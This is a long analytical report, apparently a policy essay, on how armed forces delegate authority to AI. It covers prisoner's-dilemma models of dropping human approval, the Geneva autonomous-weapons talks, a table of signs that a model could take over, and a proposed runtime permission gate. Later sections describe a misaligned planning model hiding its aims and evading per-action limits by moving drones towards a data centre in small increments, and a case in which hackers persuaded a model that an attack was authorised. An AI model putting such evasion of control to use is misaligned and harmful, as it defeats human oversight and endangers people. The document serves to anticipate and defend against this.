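If China keeps approval, the United States scores 2 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. If China drops approval, the United States scores −1 by dropping it and −6 by keeping it. The United States therefore does better by dropping approval in either case. China faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both drop approval and score −1, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get by keeping it. A promise to keep approval wouldn't help unless somebody could enforce it, because each side would gain by breaking it.

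If accidents cost 4 and everything else stays the same, the result changes:

| | China keeps approval | China drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps approval** | 0, 0 | −6, −1 |
| **US drops approval** | −1, −6 | −4, −4 |

Each side now prefers to keep approval if the other does, since 0 beats −1, but still prefers to drop it if the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because the outcome depends on how sure each side is of the other. Let *p* be the chance, in American eyes, that China has dropped approval. The United States then expects these scores:

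Keep: −6*p*

Drop: −1(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = −1 − 3*p*

Keeping approval is better as long as *p* is below 1/3. If the loss from accidents is greater than 6, keeping it is better whatever the other side does.

The two sides may also judge the harm from accidents differently. If Xi thought his officers' approval prevented few mistakes, he might rate the harm at 2. China would then do better by dropping approval, whatever the United States did. The United States would follow even if it rated the harm at 4, because a payoff of −4 is better than −6. If the Party feared losing control of its army to software, it would rate the harm higher, and restraint would be easier to maintain.

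### Which game are they playing?

It is easy to exaggerate how much time armed forces would save by removing human approval. The saving is the difference between AI with approval and AI without it, not between AI and a staff that plans by hand. Suppose software cuts the planning of a day's air attacks from 72 hours to two, and officers then review the plan for 30 minutes. Dropping the review would save only half an hour, compared with the 69.5 hours already saved.

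But half an hour is far too long when a drone swarm is approaching. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre expects large swarms to overwhelm human defenders, who will respond by giving machines more autonomy until people can't supervise everything the machines do. The threat of swarms is a good reason to let machines shoot down drones, but people could still decide where to send their own force's drones.

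Accidents can also cancel the advantage that delegation was meant to bring. Scharre considers the loss of trust in Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns more damaging than the shootdowns themselves. A country that relied on one planning agent could lose far more if it stopped trusting that agent. But if a misaligned system caused no accidents while it hid its aims, governments would act as though the harm were 1 when it was really well above 6. A takeover would also harm the rival country, and neither government has much reason to consider harm to its rival.

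The assurance game depends most on what each side can see. Satellites can count ships, but they can't show whether an officer approved a ship's orders, and a government could change the software after an inspector left. Tenders provide a partial view, but it may not last, since Probasco and colleagues report that the documents they studied are no longer online. If neither side can check, each may think the chance that the other has stopped requiring officers' approval is above a third, though talks between the two governments might lower that estimate.

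### What does each side claim about the other?

American officials have cited China for years, including to justify the Replicator drone programme. An earlier annual report to Congress described China's shift to "intelligentized" warfare, according to ASCF's *China moves toward new intelligentized approach to warfare, says Pentagon*. Scharre says the Pentagon believes it needs the most capable models, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors. These are arguments for buying more machines and adopting AI faster, but they don't show that Chinese machines have more authority than American ones.

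Scharre wants faster adoption of AI, but he blames the delays on slow purchasing, bureaucracy and military culture, not on rules or ethical worries. If he is right, the United States could adopt AI much faster without giving up human approval.

China also cites American actions as a reason to adopt military AI. According to Liu, PLA Daily called the US-Israeli campaign against Iran the first operation in which armed forces used AI throughout, from intelligence to the assessment of results. It urged the PLA to speed up its own use of AI. This is good evidence that rivalry encourages adoption, but the newspaper has also kept insisting that AI should not replace human decisions.

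Neither government has published evidence that the other delegates more to AI than it does itself. Much more is publicly known about US use of AI in combat, because of Maven's role in the war with Iran. China's tenders include some ambitious command systems, but there is no comparable public record of the PLA using them in war. Intelligence agencies may know more, but NBR, working from open sources, judges that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

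It is also uncertain whether China is racing to build AI that could attempt a takeover. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a 2025 paper by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. He found little evidence of a government-led Chinese effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, but acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector. American officials who assume the worst about that sector could be wrong, but in the assurance game a mistaken belief is enough to make both sides drop human approval.

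## Do international norms limit what armed forces delegate?

China and the United States would both find restraint easier if each trusted the other to keep requiring human approval. An international rule might help create that trust, but no treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva ended without ordering negotiations on a binding treaty. Governments gave themselves two more years to write a text that may be voluntary.

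### What governments have already accepted

The law of armed conflict covers autonomous weapons like any others. Its duties fall on states and people, so a commander must still respect distinction and proportionality when software carries out the attack. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires members to check whether using a new weapon would break the law, but they don't have to publish the result. The United States and Turkey never joined that protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

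Legal reviews work best for weapons that don't change. After a review is finished, an update can allow a weapon that only guided itself to a chosen target to select targets itself, and governments have not agreed when a modified weapon needs a new review. An American delegate acknowledged this in September 2026, according to a machine transcript of a meeting to prepare for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

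Other texts have wide support but aren't binding. In 2025 the UN General Assembly reaffirmed the existing rule that armed forces must not use autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in one of the Assembly's committees to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

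The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and nearly 60 countries have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. The endorsing countries promise that senior officials will oversee the most consequential uses, that their forces will test AI systems for as long as the systems are in service, and that they will be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers military AI in general, including planning software as well as weapons. But it is voluntary, and it does not limit the authority a government may give such software.

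A series of summits on responsible military AI also began in 2023, in The Hague. About 60 countries endorsed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. The documents differed, so the numbers don't prove that support has collapsed, but the United States and China, whose restraint matters most, are no easier to persuade than before.

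### The dispute over "control"

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. They have discussed the subject since 2014. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to draft the elements of an agreement by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding.

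The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, armed forces would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They would also make sure that they could deactivate the weapon and that it could not significantly change its own mission without human involvement.

The United States objected to the word "control", and in March it reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. The difference could be important because a commander can exercise judgement once, before launch, whereas control suggests that somebody can still intervene afterwards. American officials argued that existing law was enough and preferred guidelines to a treaty. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Russia, India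 and Turkey took a similar view. According to diplomats quoted there, the United States had formally approached at least six countries for support.

The group's report, officially adopted on 4 September, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or the need for weapons to be predictable and explainable.

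Even the wording on control is less firm than it looks. During the last week, a speaker in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". Several delegates later spoke of "control and human judgment", which leaves room to argue that the control need not be human. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the text as creating new legal standards or requiring constant human control.

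### Two more years

By September, 76 states wanted to move to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed doing so at the November conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries backed binding rules at the conference and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

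Russia did the most to obstruct the talks. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and the last session ran until after four in the morning. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting, says diplomats accused Russia of acting in bad faith but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to accept one.

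The positions of some European states are less clear. The Guardian lists France and Germany among the countries that preferred a voluntary deal. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the campaign group Article 36, reports that both had earlier joined 40 other states in calling the draft ready to negotiate. Both reports can be true, because a government can want to negotiate a text without wanting it to be binding.

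The conference told the expert group "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument (Bot Mutiny, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva*, 2026). The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said members would decide at the end whether the instrument would be binding, voluntary or a mixture (Yeni Şafak, *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*). This is some progress, because members have now agreed to produce an instrument and not only to discuss its elements. But Russia can still veto the result. Even if it doesn't, a binding protocol could hardly take effect before 2029, because governments would have to ratify it after the talks end.

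### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are also talking directly. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". During the week of the Geneva conference, American officials said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3. The two countries appear to have published no commitment on conventional weapons to match their 2024 statement on nuclear ones.

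An incident channel would only slightly reduce American doubts about whether Chinese officers approve their drones' orders, because it can't show whether they do. It might be more useful when something goes wrong. If a planning agent began moving drones towards a border without orders, the other side would probably see preparations for an attack, and a call could establish that neither government wanted one. But a government that had lost control of its drones might hesitate to tell its main rival, because the admission would reveal how weak its defences were.

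### Landmines and blinding lasers

Two earlier bans give some idea of whether rules like these would change what armed forces do. The first is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. Governments that wanted a full ban negotiated it outside the CCW, which had agreed only to restrict mines. More than 160 countries joined, and together they destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States and Russia stayed out. The United States has hardly used such mines since the 1991 Gulf War, but Russia has laid them in large numbers in Ukraine.

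In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and doesn't let a country at war withdraw until the fighting ends. Most members have stayed, but those with the most reason to fear an invasion decided that they could no longer accept the ban. Armed forces under the same kind of threat would be the most tempted to stop requiring human approval.

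The five countries had to announce their departure and wait six months, which gave others time to object or prepare, but a state could stop requiring human approval immediately, without telling anyone.

The ban on blinding lasers is in some ways more encouraging. CCW members adopted it in 1995, before armies had fielded the weapons widely, and the United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser the same year. China, which had been offering a portable blinding laser for export, reportedly stopped making it around 2000. There is no public record of any army using blinding lasers on a large scale, even though the protocol doesn't provide for inspections.

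Campaigners can cite the protocol on blinding lasers, a preventive ban that major powers accepted by consensus. But armies gave up very little, because soldiers can already stop an enemy with rifles, and the protocol still permits lasers that dazzle people temporarily or damage sensors. Autonomy is much more valuable to armies, as the drone war in Ukraine suggests, so governments will be much less willing to give it up.

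### Why an inspector could miss the change

Human approval is much harder to verify than the destruction of mines, because the same weapon can work with or without it. An inspector can count mines in a depot and watch engineers destroy them. But if an army shows inspectors a thousand drones whose software waits for an operator before attacking, technicians could load a different version onto every drone after the inspectors leave.

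The chair of the expert group dealt with part of this problem when he explained that its definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a drone that could attack on its own would count even if its operator normally approved each shot. But inspectors would need to examine the software to know what the drone could do. Turkey insisted that the text must not require states to share source code, and other arms producers would probably agree.

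Records could help. Each time an operator approved an attack, the system could add an entry to a log, and the army could publish a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters an entry. Months later, an inspector could pick some attacks at random and ask to see their entries. If 5% of the attacks had gone ahead without approval, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of:

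1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The inspector could therefore detect fairly rare violations without seeing most of an army's secrets. But this works only if the log is complete and accurate, and an army could leave out some attacks or let the software enter the approvals itself. Even with a perfect log, the inspector could verify formal authority much better than effective authority.

### Norms without inspectors

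Supporters of new rules reply that norms don't depend mainly on inspections. Governments write them into domestic rules, which their own lawyers then apply. Arms sellers make them conditions of export, and leaders worry that breaking them would hurt their country's reputation. American policy on anti-personnel mines supports this reply. The United States restricted exports in 1992 and largely stopped using the mines without joining the treaty that bans them. But such restraint can weaken, and in 2024 the United States supplied the mines to Ukraine.

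Domestic rules on autonomous weapons have often influenced international ones. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 required "appropriate levels of human judgment" years before the UN draft used similar words. Like the directive, the chair's explanation of the UN definition distinguishes a particular formation chosen by people from a whole class of targets. The United States would probably comply with an international text that repeats what the Pentagon already requires, but its compliance would be little evidence that the text had restrained anyone. The text might have more effect on countries without such rules.

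Export conditions could restrain buyers who depend on a foreign supplier. The seller could deliver drones with target selection locked and refuse to unlock it. Such conditions would be much less effective against a country that can build target selection on its own, as Russia seems to have done with a cheap computer.

Reputation seems to matter even to a country fighting for survival. The Ukrainian government's silence about the reported test near Chasiv Yar suggests that it sees some harm in admitting to attacks that its own policy forbids. But a government that fears embarrassment may hide what it does, and other governments then know even less about how much their rivals have delegated.

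### The power to assign missions

The Geneva talks are about attacks. The expert group's draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator. An AI system that assigned missions to thousands of drones would fall outside that description if the drones needed human approval to fire, even though the power to assign missions is the one that matters most for a takeover.

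The draft's clause against weapons changing their own missions came closest to addressing this power. In September, France listed such limits among the elements missing from the adopted report. The original clause applied to the weapon, not to headquarters software that wrote the mission. Turkey also read the text as permitting autonomous functions within a mission that a human had authorised, and an officer could authorise a mission as broad as "defend this region".

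The draft and the Political Declaration touch on some of the other properties that make a grant of authority dangerous:

| Property | Closest international provision | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of targets and area | The December 2025 draft would limit both | It sets no maximum |
| Duration | The draft would limit how long a weapon operates alone | Permission that officers renew without review |
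| Weapons under one model or its copies | The draft would limit the number of attacks | How many weapons one model may direct |
| Power to choose missions | The draft would stop a weapon significantly changing its own mission | Software that assigns missions to other weapons |
| Ability to resist withdrawal | The draft and the Political Declaration call for a way to switch systems off | A system that hides its aims or acts first |
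| Independence from crews, fuel and repair | None | Everything |

None of these provisions is binding, and the adopted report may contain fewer of them than the draft. Panama complained that the report had lost some of the practical guidance on how people should exercise control.

The omission of tasking authority is understandable, because diplomats working from the law of armed conflict want to protect people from unlawful attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives priority to banning autonomous weapons that target people. That ban would protect many civilians and soldiers. It would also make it harder for a misaligned system to threaten the people who came to shut it down, but only if armed forces built their weapons so that software could not remove the restriction.

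Governments would probably resist a rule about tasking even more than a rule about weapons, because such a rule would govern how they run their own headquarters. The new mandate doesn't prevent the expert group from considering one, but any of the convention's 128 members could block it.

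## Which observable changes would show that delegation had become a route to takeover?

No treaty requires a government to announce that software now assigns its army's missions, so outsiders would have to infer it from changes they can see. Intelligence analysts have a similar problem when they judge whether a hostile army is preparing to attack. In one of their methods, called indications and warning, Wirtz says analysts look for changes in an opponent's posture that make dangerous activity more likely. The method doesn't try to predict who will attack or when. Proctor (2024) says its purpose is to prompt a response, so a sign is useful only if it appears while people can still act.

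A government could apply the method to its own armed forces to check whether they meet, or nearly meet, both conditions for a takeover: one model can assign missions to enough weapons to hold off the forces that still obey humans, and people can't withdraw that authority in time. Meeting these conditions can be dangerous even if the model is harmless. Stix and colleagues call a similar situation a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough access and permissions to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong.

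Other signs concern the model itself. Chin and colleagues cite seven, including deception, scheming and acquiring resources without permission. A capable model might hide all of these, but it would have more trouble hiding people's staffing decisions.

### How much should one sign change a forecast?

Suppose an army abolishes the teams that could plan its operations by hand if the software failed. The chance of this might be 60% if the danger is real and 15% if it isn't, since an army might also do it to save money. A forecaster who had put the danger at 10% can imagine 100 such armies. Ten are in danger, and six of those abolish the teams. Of the other 90, 13.5 do so on average. The danger is therefore real in 6 of the 19.5 armies that show the sign:

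(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15) ≈ 31%

The estimate triples, but the danger is still more likely to be absent than present. The sign's strength is the ratio of the two chances, 60/15 = 4.

The starting estimate matters too. The same sign would raise a sceptic's estimate from 1% to only about 4%, but would raise another person's from 30% to 63%, even if the two agreed completely about the evidence. The National Academies discuss a method in which analysts tally the evidence consistent with each hypothesis, and note the objection that it ignores how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with.

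Analysts can also easily count the same evidence twice. If an army short of officers lets missions go ahead unless somebody objects, that change might have a ratio of 3. Multiplying it by the 4 for the abolished teams gives 12, which would raise the estimate from 10% to 57%. But a shortage of officers could explain both changes. If the first change makes abolishing the teams more likely even in a safe army, the ratio for the abolished teams might fall from 4 to 2, and the estimate would rise only to 40%.

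### Nine signs

The signs below follow mainly from the properties that make a grant of authority dangerous, such as how long it lasts and how many weapons one model directs.

| Sign | Where it would appear | What would count | Innocent explanation | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic modes used for attack or left on by default | Manuals, default settings | Automatic attack becomes the normal setting | Jamming or speed leaves no other way to hit the target | Reported on a small scale in Russia and Ukraine; no reported American case |
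| Weapons continue after losing contact | Lost-link settings, tenders | The weapon may choose a new target by itself | A pilot has already chosen the target | Established for finishing an attack; limited evidence for choosing targets |
| Approval by exception | Command software, staff procedures | Armed missions go ahead unless an officer objects | Routine flights don't need individual approval | Long used in missile defence; no public case for assigning missions |
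| Orders without a human sender | Account permissions, message logs | A model's message binds armed units | The software only relays an order an officer has signed | No public case |
| One model across many units | Contracts, software records | The same model assigns missions in several commands or allied forces | One product is cheaper to buy and maintain | Maven is widespread, but the Pentagon wants several model suppliers |
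| No staff able to take over by hand | Staffing tables, exercise schedules | Nobody can plan operations without the software | Software has removed clerical work | Unknown |
| No power to switch the model off | Shutdown drills | A drill fails, or commanders can't afford to hold one | A short interruption would endanger troops | Replacing Claude took months; no public drill results |
| Weaker review or monitoring | Audits, waivers | Open-ended waivers, or nobody watching a system in service | The old procedures were slow | Partly present in the United States |
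| A machine's assessment triggers a nuclear alert | Alert procedures, exercises | Forces go on alert without separate confirmation from people and sensors | Better analysis might prevent false alarms | No public case; procedures are secret |

The list includes no sign that weapons have stopped depending on human crews. One such sign would be robots that load, fuel and repair weapons, because they could keep a system fighting after people stopped servicing it. Ukraine's ground robots already carry supplies, but people still have to maintain the robots.

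The scores in the next table are rough judgements. They apply if an observer who can see inside the armed force finds the change described under "what would count". Each final figure is a starting estimate of 10%, revised for that sign alone.

| Sign | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders without a human sender | 90% | 9% | 10 | 53% |
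| No power to switch the model off | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% |
| No staff able to take over by hand | 60% | 15% | 4 | 31% |
| Approval by exception | 75% | 25% | 3 | 25% |
| Machine assessment triggers a nuclear alert | 15% | 5% | 3 | 25% |
| One model across many units | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| Automatic modes used for attack or left on by default | 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% |
| Weaker review or monitoring | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 13% |
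| Weapons continue after losing contact | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 12% |
| New commands, budgets and speeches | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 11% |

### Who sends the orders, and who could stop them?

Orders without a human sender score highest because a model whose messages armed units must obey already has the authority to assign them tasks. The score isn't higher because an army might allow such orders for a dozen drones and never extend them to other units. The change could be as small as one new account permission, so an inspector would need to see the permissions.

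The inspector would also need to know what officers do with the drafts. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe how a person can turn from a decision-maker into a supervisor when software filters and ranks the options before that person sees them. As the software gains autonomy, human authority shifts towards the people who design and authorise the system. To test how closely an officer reads the drafts, the inspector could insert 20 obviously bad orders that a later check would cancel. An officer who stopped 18 would be supervising the software, but if he stopped only two, the model would in effect be issuing the orders, even though a human sent each one.

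A drill is the best way to find out whether people can still switch a model off. A good drill would begin with odd behaviour that might be a malfunction, and time how long officers take to notice it, agree on what to do and cut the model off. A drill that begins with an order to disconnect the software measures only the last and easiest step. The force would then have to operate without the model for a day or two. If commanders said they couldn't spare it for that long, that would be strong evidence of dependence.

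The president's June order bars suppliers from disabling important systems without approval. It also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their products, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Officers can still disconnect a model under either rule, so neither rule removes their power to switch it off. But both rules leave fewer people outside the armed forces who could stop a model or refuse to supply it, so the officers' ability to disconnect it matters more.

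Staff cuts are harder to interpret, because much of the work that software replaces is clerical. The size of the staff matters less than whether anyone still practises planning without the software. In *Anticipating Surprise*, a book on strategic warning, Grabo notes that early evidence may be fragmentary, or may be the absence of something an analyst would expect. Here, the evidence might be that an annual exercise in planning by hand is no longer on the schedule.

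### Signs with other likely causes

Combat gives armies good reasons to make several of these changes without putting a model in command. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 drone could pursue a chosen target after losing their data link, according to Just Security. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the groups of targets, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. This behaviour is a weak sign of a route to takeover because jamming explains it well, and because a hostile AI can't steer a drone that nobody can reach. It would be more worrying if a drone that lost contact could join other drones and begin a mission nobody had assigned.

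Automatic attack scores a little higher. *Just Security* interprets the Pentagon's directive to mean that the United States currently authorises no fully autonomous offensive weapon, and says it knows of no report that it does. But the Pentagon has never said so directly. A manual that made automatic attack the default would be more informative than any single strike, because a default can last for years, as Patriot's did.

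Approval by exception, in which software acts unless a person objects, is a significant sign only if it covers armed missions. Using it to schedule supply flights just reduces paperwork. If it also covers the movement of armed drones, the software can position a force during one busy night. The ratio is only 3 because a shortage of operators could lead an army to either arrangement.

The use of one model across many units is only a weak sign that they have given it much authority, since every headquarters might use it just to write summaries. The sign is stronger if the units also let it assign missions. Pentagon software rules that took effect in September require teams to record which models and versions they use to write or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An auditor could use such records to check whether one model had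 helped write the software for many different weapons, which would be hard to discover by examining the weapons.

The same rules require a person to check and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical functions, which is evidence against a general collapse of review. But the GAO found doubts about monitoring and warned that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI was "at risk of lapsing again", Military Times reports. Hegseth's counter-drone memo asks for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days and forbids repeat safety reviews unless a material change creates a new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The Pentagon says the memo doesn't alter the rules for using the weapons.

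Quicker reviews alone are a poor sign of danger. Armies have many reasons to want faster paperwork, and a ten-day review may be enough for a jammer that another service has already tested. Waivers that nobody ever ends, or planning agents that nobody monitors after deployment, would be much better signs.

A state could give a model dangerous authority over conventional forces and never connect it to nuclear alerts, so the nuclear sign is unlikely to appear even in a dangerous case. Its absence should lower the estimate only from 10% to about 9%. If it did appear, people would have to respond regardless of what it implied about takeover, because a false alert could start a war.

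### Budgets, new commands and speeches

Project Agincourt's leaders plan, by 7 January 2027, to send President Trump a candidate to lead the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, Vincent reports. Their memo adds that if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This is delegation between officials rather than to AI, though a keyword search for military delegation would probably pick it up. The Army also wants to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review. The term could cover anything from a launcher that drives itself to one that chooses its targets.

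An army might do all this whether or not it meant to let software assign missions. Most of these announcements also result from one policy, so ten are hardly better evidence than one. The Army's plan would become informative if the Army published a manual specifying who approves each shot.

Names are an even less reliable indicator. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, but the office's existing programmes continued unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The Marine Corps had already told its staff to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents. A count of the phrase in military papers would therefore rise sharply without any change in what the machines do.

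Reassuring speeches are weak evidence too. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no significant military operation should go ahead on an AI's decision alone. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that he gave no details, and that the Americans haven't explained whether a person could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each attack. China's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. A government that had already let software run a campaign could make the same promise if a person had approved the campaign at the start.

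### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can't see most of the places where strong signs would appear. Armed forces keep the rules of engagement for particular operations secret because an enemy could exploit them. Those rules may determine whether a drone has to wait for approval. Account permissions, message logs and nuclear alert procedures are usually secret too.

In a 2022 report, the GAO found that the Pentagon's first inventory of its AI work excluded classified activities, so even a complete list of unclassified projects could omit the ones that matter most. Hoodline's *Trump Fast Tracks Military AI, Vows It Will Not Trample Rights* (2026) reports that the June order also requires a classified annex.

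Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon is starting a pilot programme that uses AI to manage classification. The programme is meant to fix outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information, and it might release more documents. But if a model helped decide which records about military AI stayed secret, auditors would need to check its choices themselves.

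Secrecy mainly weakens the evidence from silence. If the army that might abolish its planning teams could not hide the fact, seeing the teams still in place would lower a 10% estimate to 5%. Suppose instead that the army could hide the change half the time, whether or not the danger was real. The chance that an outsider sees the sign falls to 30% if the danger is real and 7.5% if it isn't. The ratio is still 4, so a sighting is as informative as before. But seeing nothing now lowers the estimate much less:

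(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.925) ≈ 7.8%

If the army could hide the change nine times out of ten, finding no strong signs in the public record would leave the estimate at 9.6%. Such a record is therefore only modestly reassuring.

Some evidence still becomes public. Manuals are probably the most useful, because an army has to tell many soldiers the default setting of their equipment. Tenders can show that a force wants software to send orders, but not whether the software worked, and some of China's have disappeared from the web. Suppliers' descriptions are less reliable because, as *Just Security* warns, contractors use whatever terms win contracts.

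Exercises may become more informative. Project Agincourt's leaders have promised that the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems it buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Observers could ask whether any exercise included a day without the software, and how many people supported each operator. The nominee to lead the new command will need Senate confirmation, so senators can ask him under oath whether any software may assign missions to armed units.

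Accident reports can show exactly who or what made a decision, as they did after the Patriot shootdowns, but they would miss a misaligned model that had not yet had an opportunity to act. Annett and Giordano also point out that if the system that recommended an attack supplies the data for judging its results, officers may infer success without ever observing it. Some accidents would then never be reported.

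### Limits that work while a system runs

Preventing the change would be much better than watching for signs of it. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli argues that current American policy requires human judgement but provides no mechanism to enforce it. A commander is held responsible for a decision she did not make if a system acts by default and finishes before a supervisor can intervene.

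Oktenli proposes a separate mechanism between the AI system and the weapon. When the AI proposes an action, the mechanism checks whether the AI has permission to take it, then lets the action proceed, passes it to a person, holds it or aborts it. The check sits outside the model, preferably anchored in hardware the model can't control, because an enemy may be able to persuade a model to ignore its limits. He cites an attack disclosed in 2025, in which hackers persuaded a model that breaking into about thirty organisations was an authorised exercise.

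Before an action with serious consequences, the system would have to pause for a limited time and abort if no authorisation arrived. This reverses approval by exception, in which the system goes ahead unless someone objects. The system's freedom to act would also depend on the target, so it might gather more sensor data by itself but need a person's approval for a strike near protected civilian buildings. The mechanism has the advantage of treating the AI as a black box, so an army could use it without understanding how the model reaches its decisions.

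Aborting by default suits an attack on a building better than defence against a fast missile. A crew with 12 seconds to respond might lose its ship while the system waited. An officer could authorise a defensive mode in advance for a single evening, but the mechanism would then have to end the permission on time and not renew it without her approval.

The proposal has a more serious weakness against takeover. Oktenli gives repositioning as an example of a low-stakes, reversible action that software might take alone, but a hostile planning agent would need exactly that ability. Suppose the agent may move up to 50 armed drones a night without approval, and it moves 20 to fields near a data centre every night for ten nights. Each move is within its limit, yet 200 armed drones end up around the building. Oktenli warns that harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, and that checking each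 step separately will miss it.

The mechanism would therefore also have to count the weapons a model sends to each area. It could require a person's approval once more than 30 of those sent in the past month were within reach of a data centre, a headquarters or a power station. Someone would have to choose those places and numbers, and the model must not be able to change them, for instance by helping to write an update to the mechanism's software. The mechanism also couldn't stop an order that a model had persuaded an officer to send himself.

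So far this is one author's proposal, with no published tests. Oktenli thinks commanders would welcome it because they won't trust autonomous systems in a fight unless they can set limits on them. That may be true before a war, but during one, officers frustrated by the pauses might ask for higher limits each week, and each request could look reasonable. The mechanism would at least record those requests, and an auditor could see whether anyone later lowered the limits.
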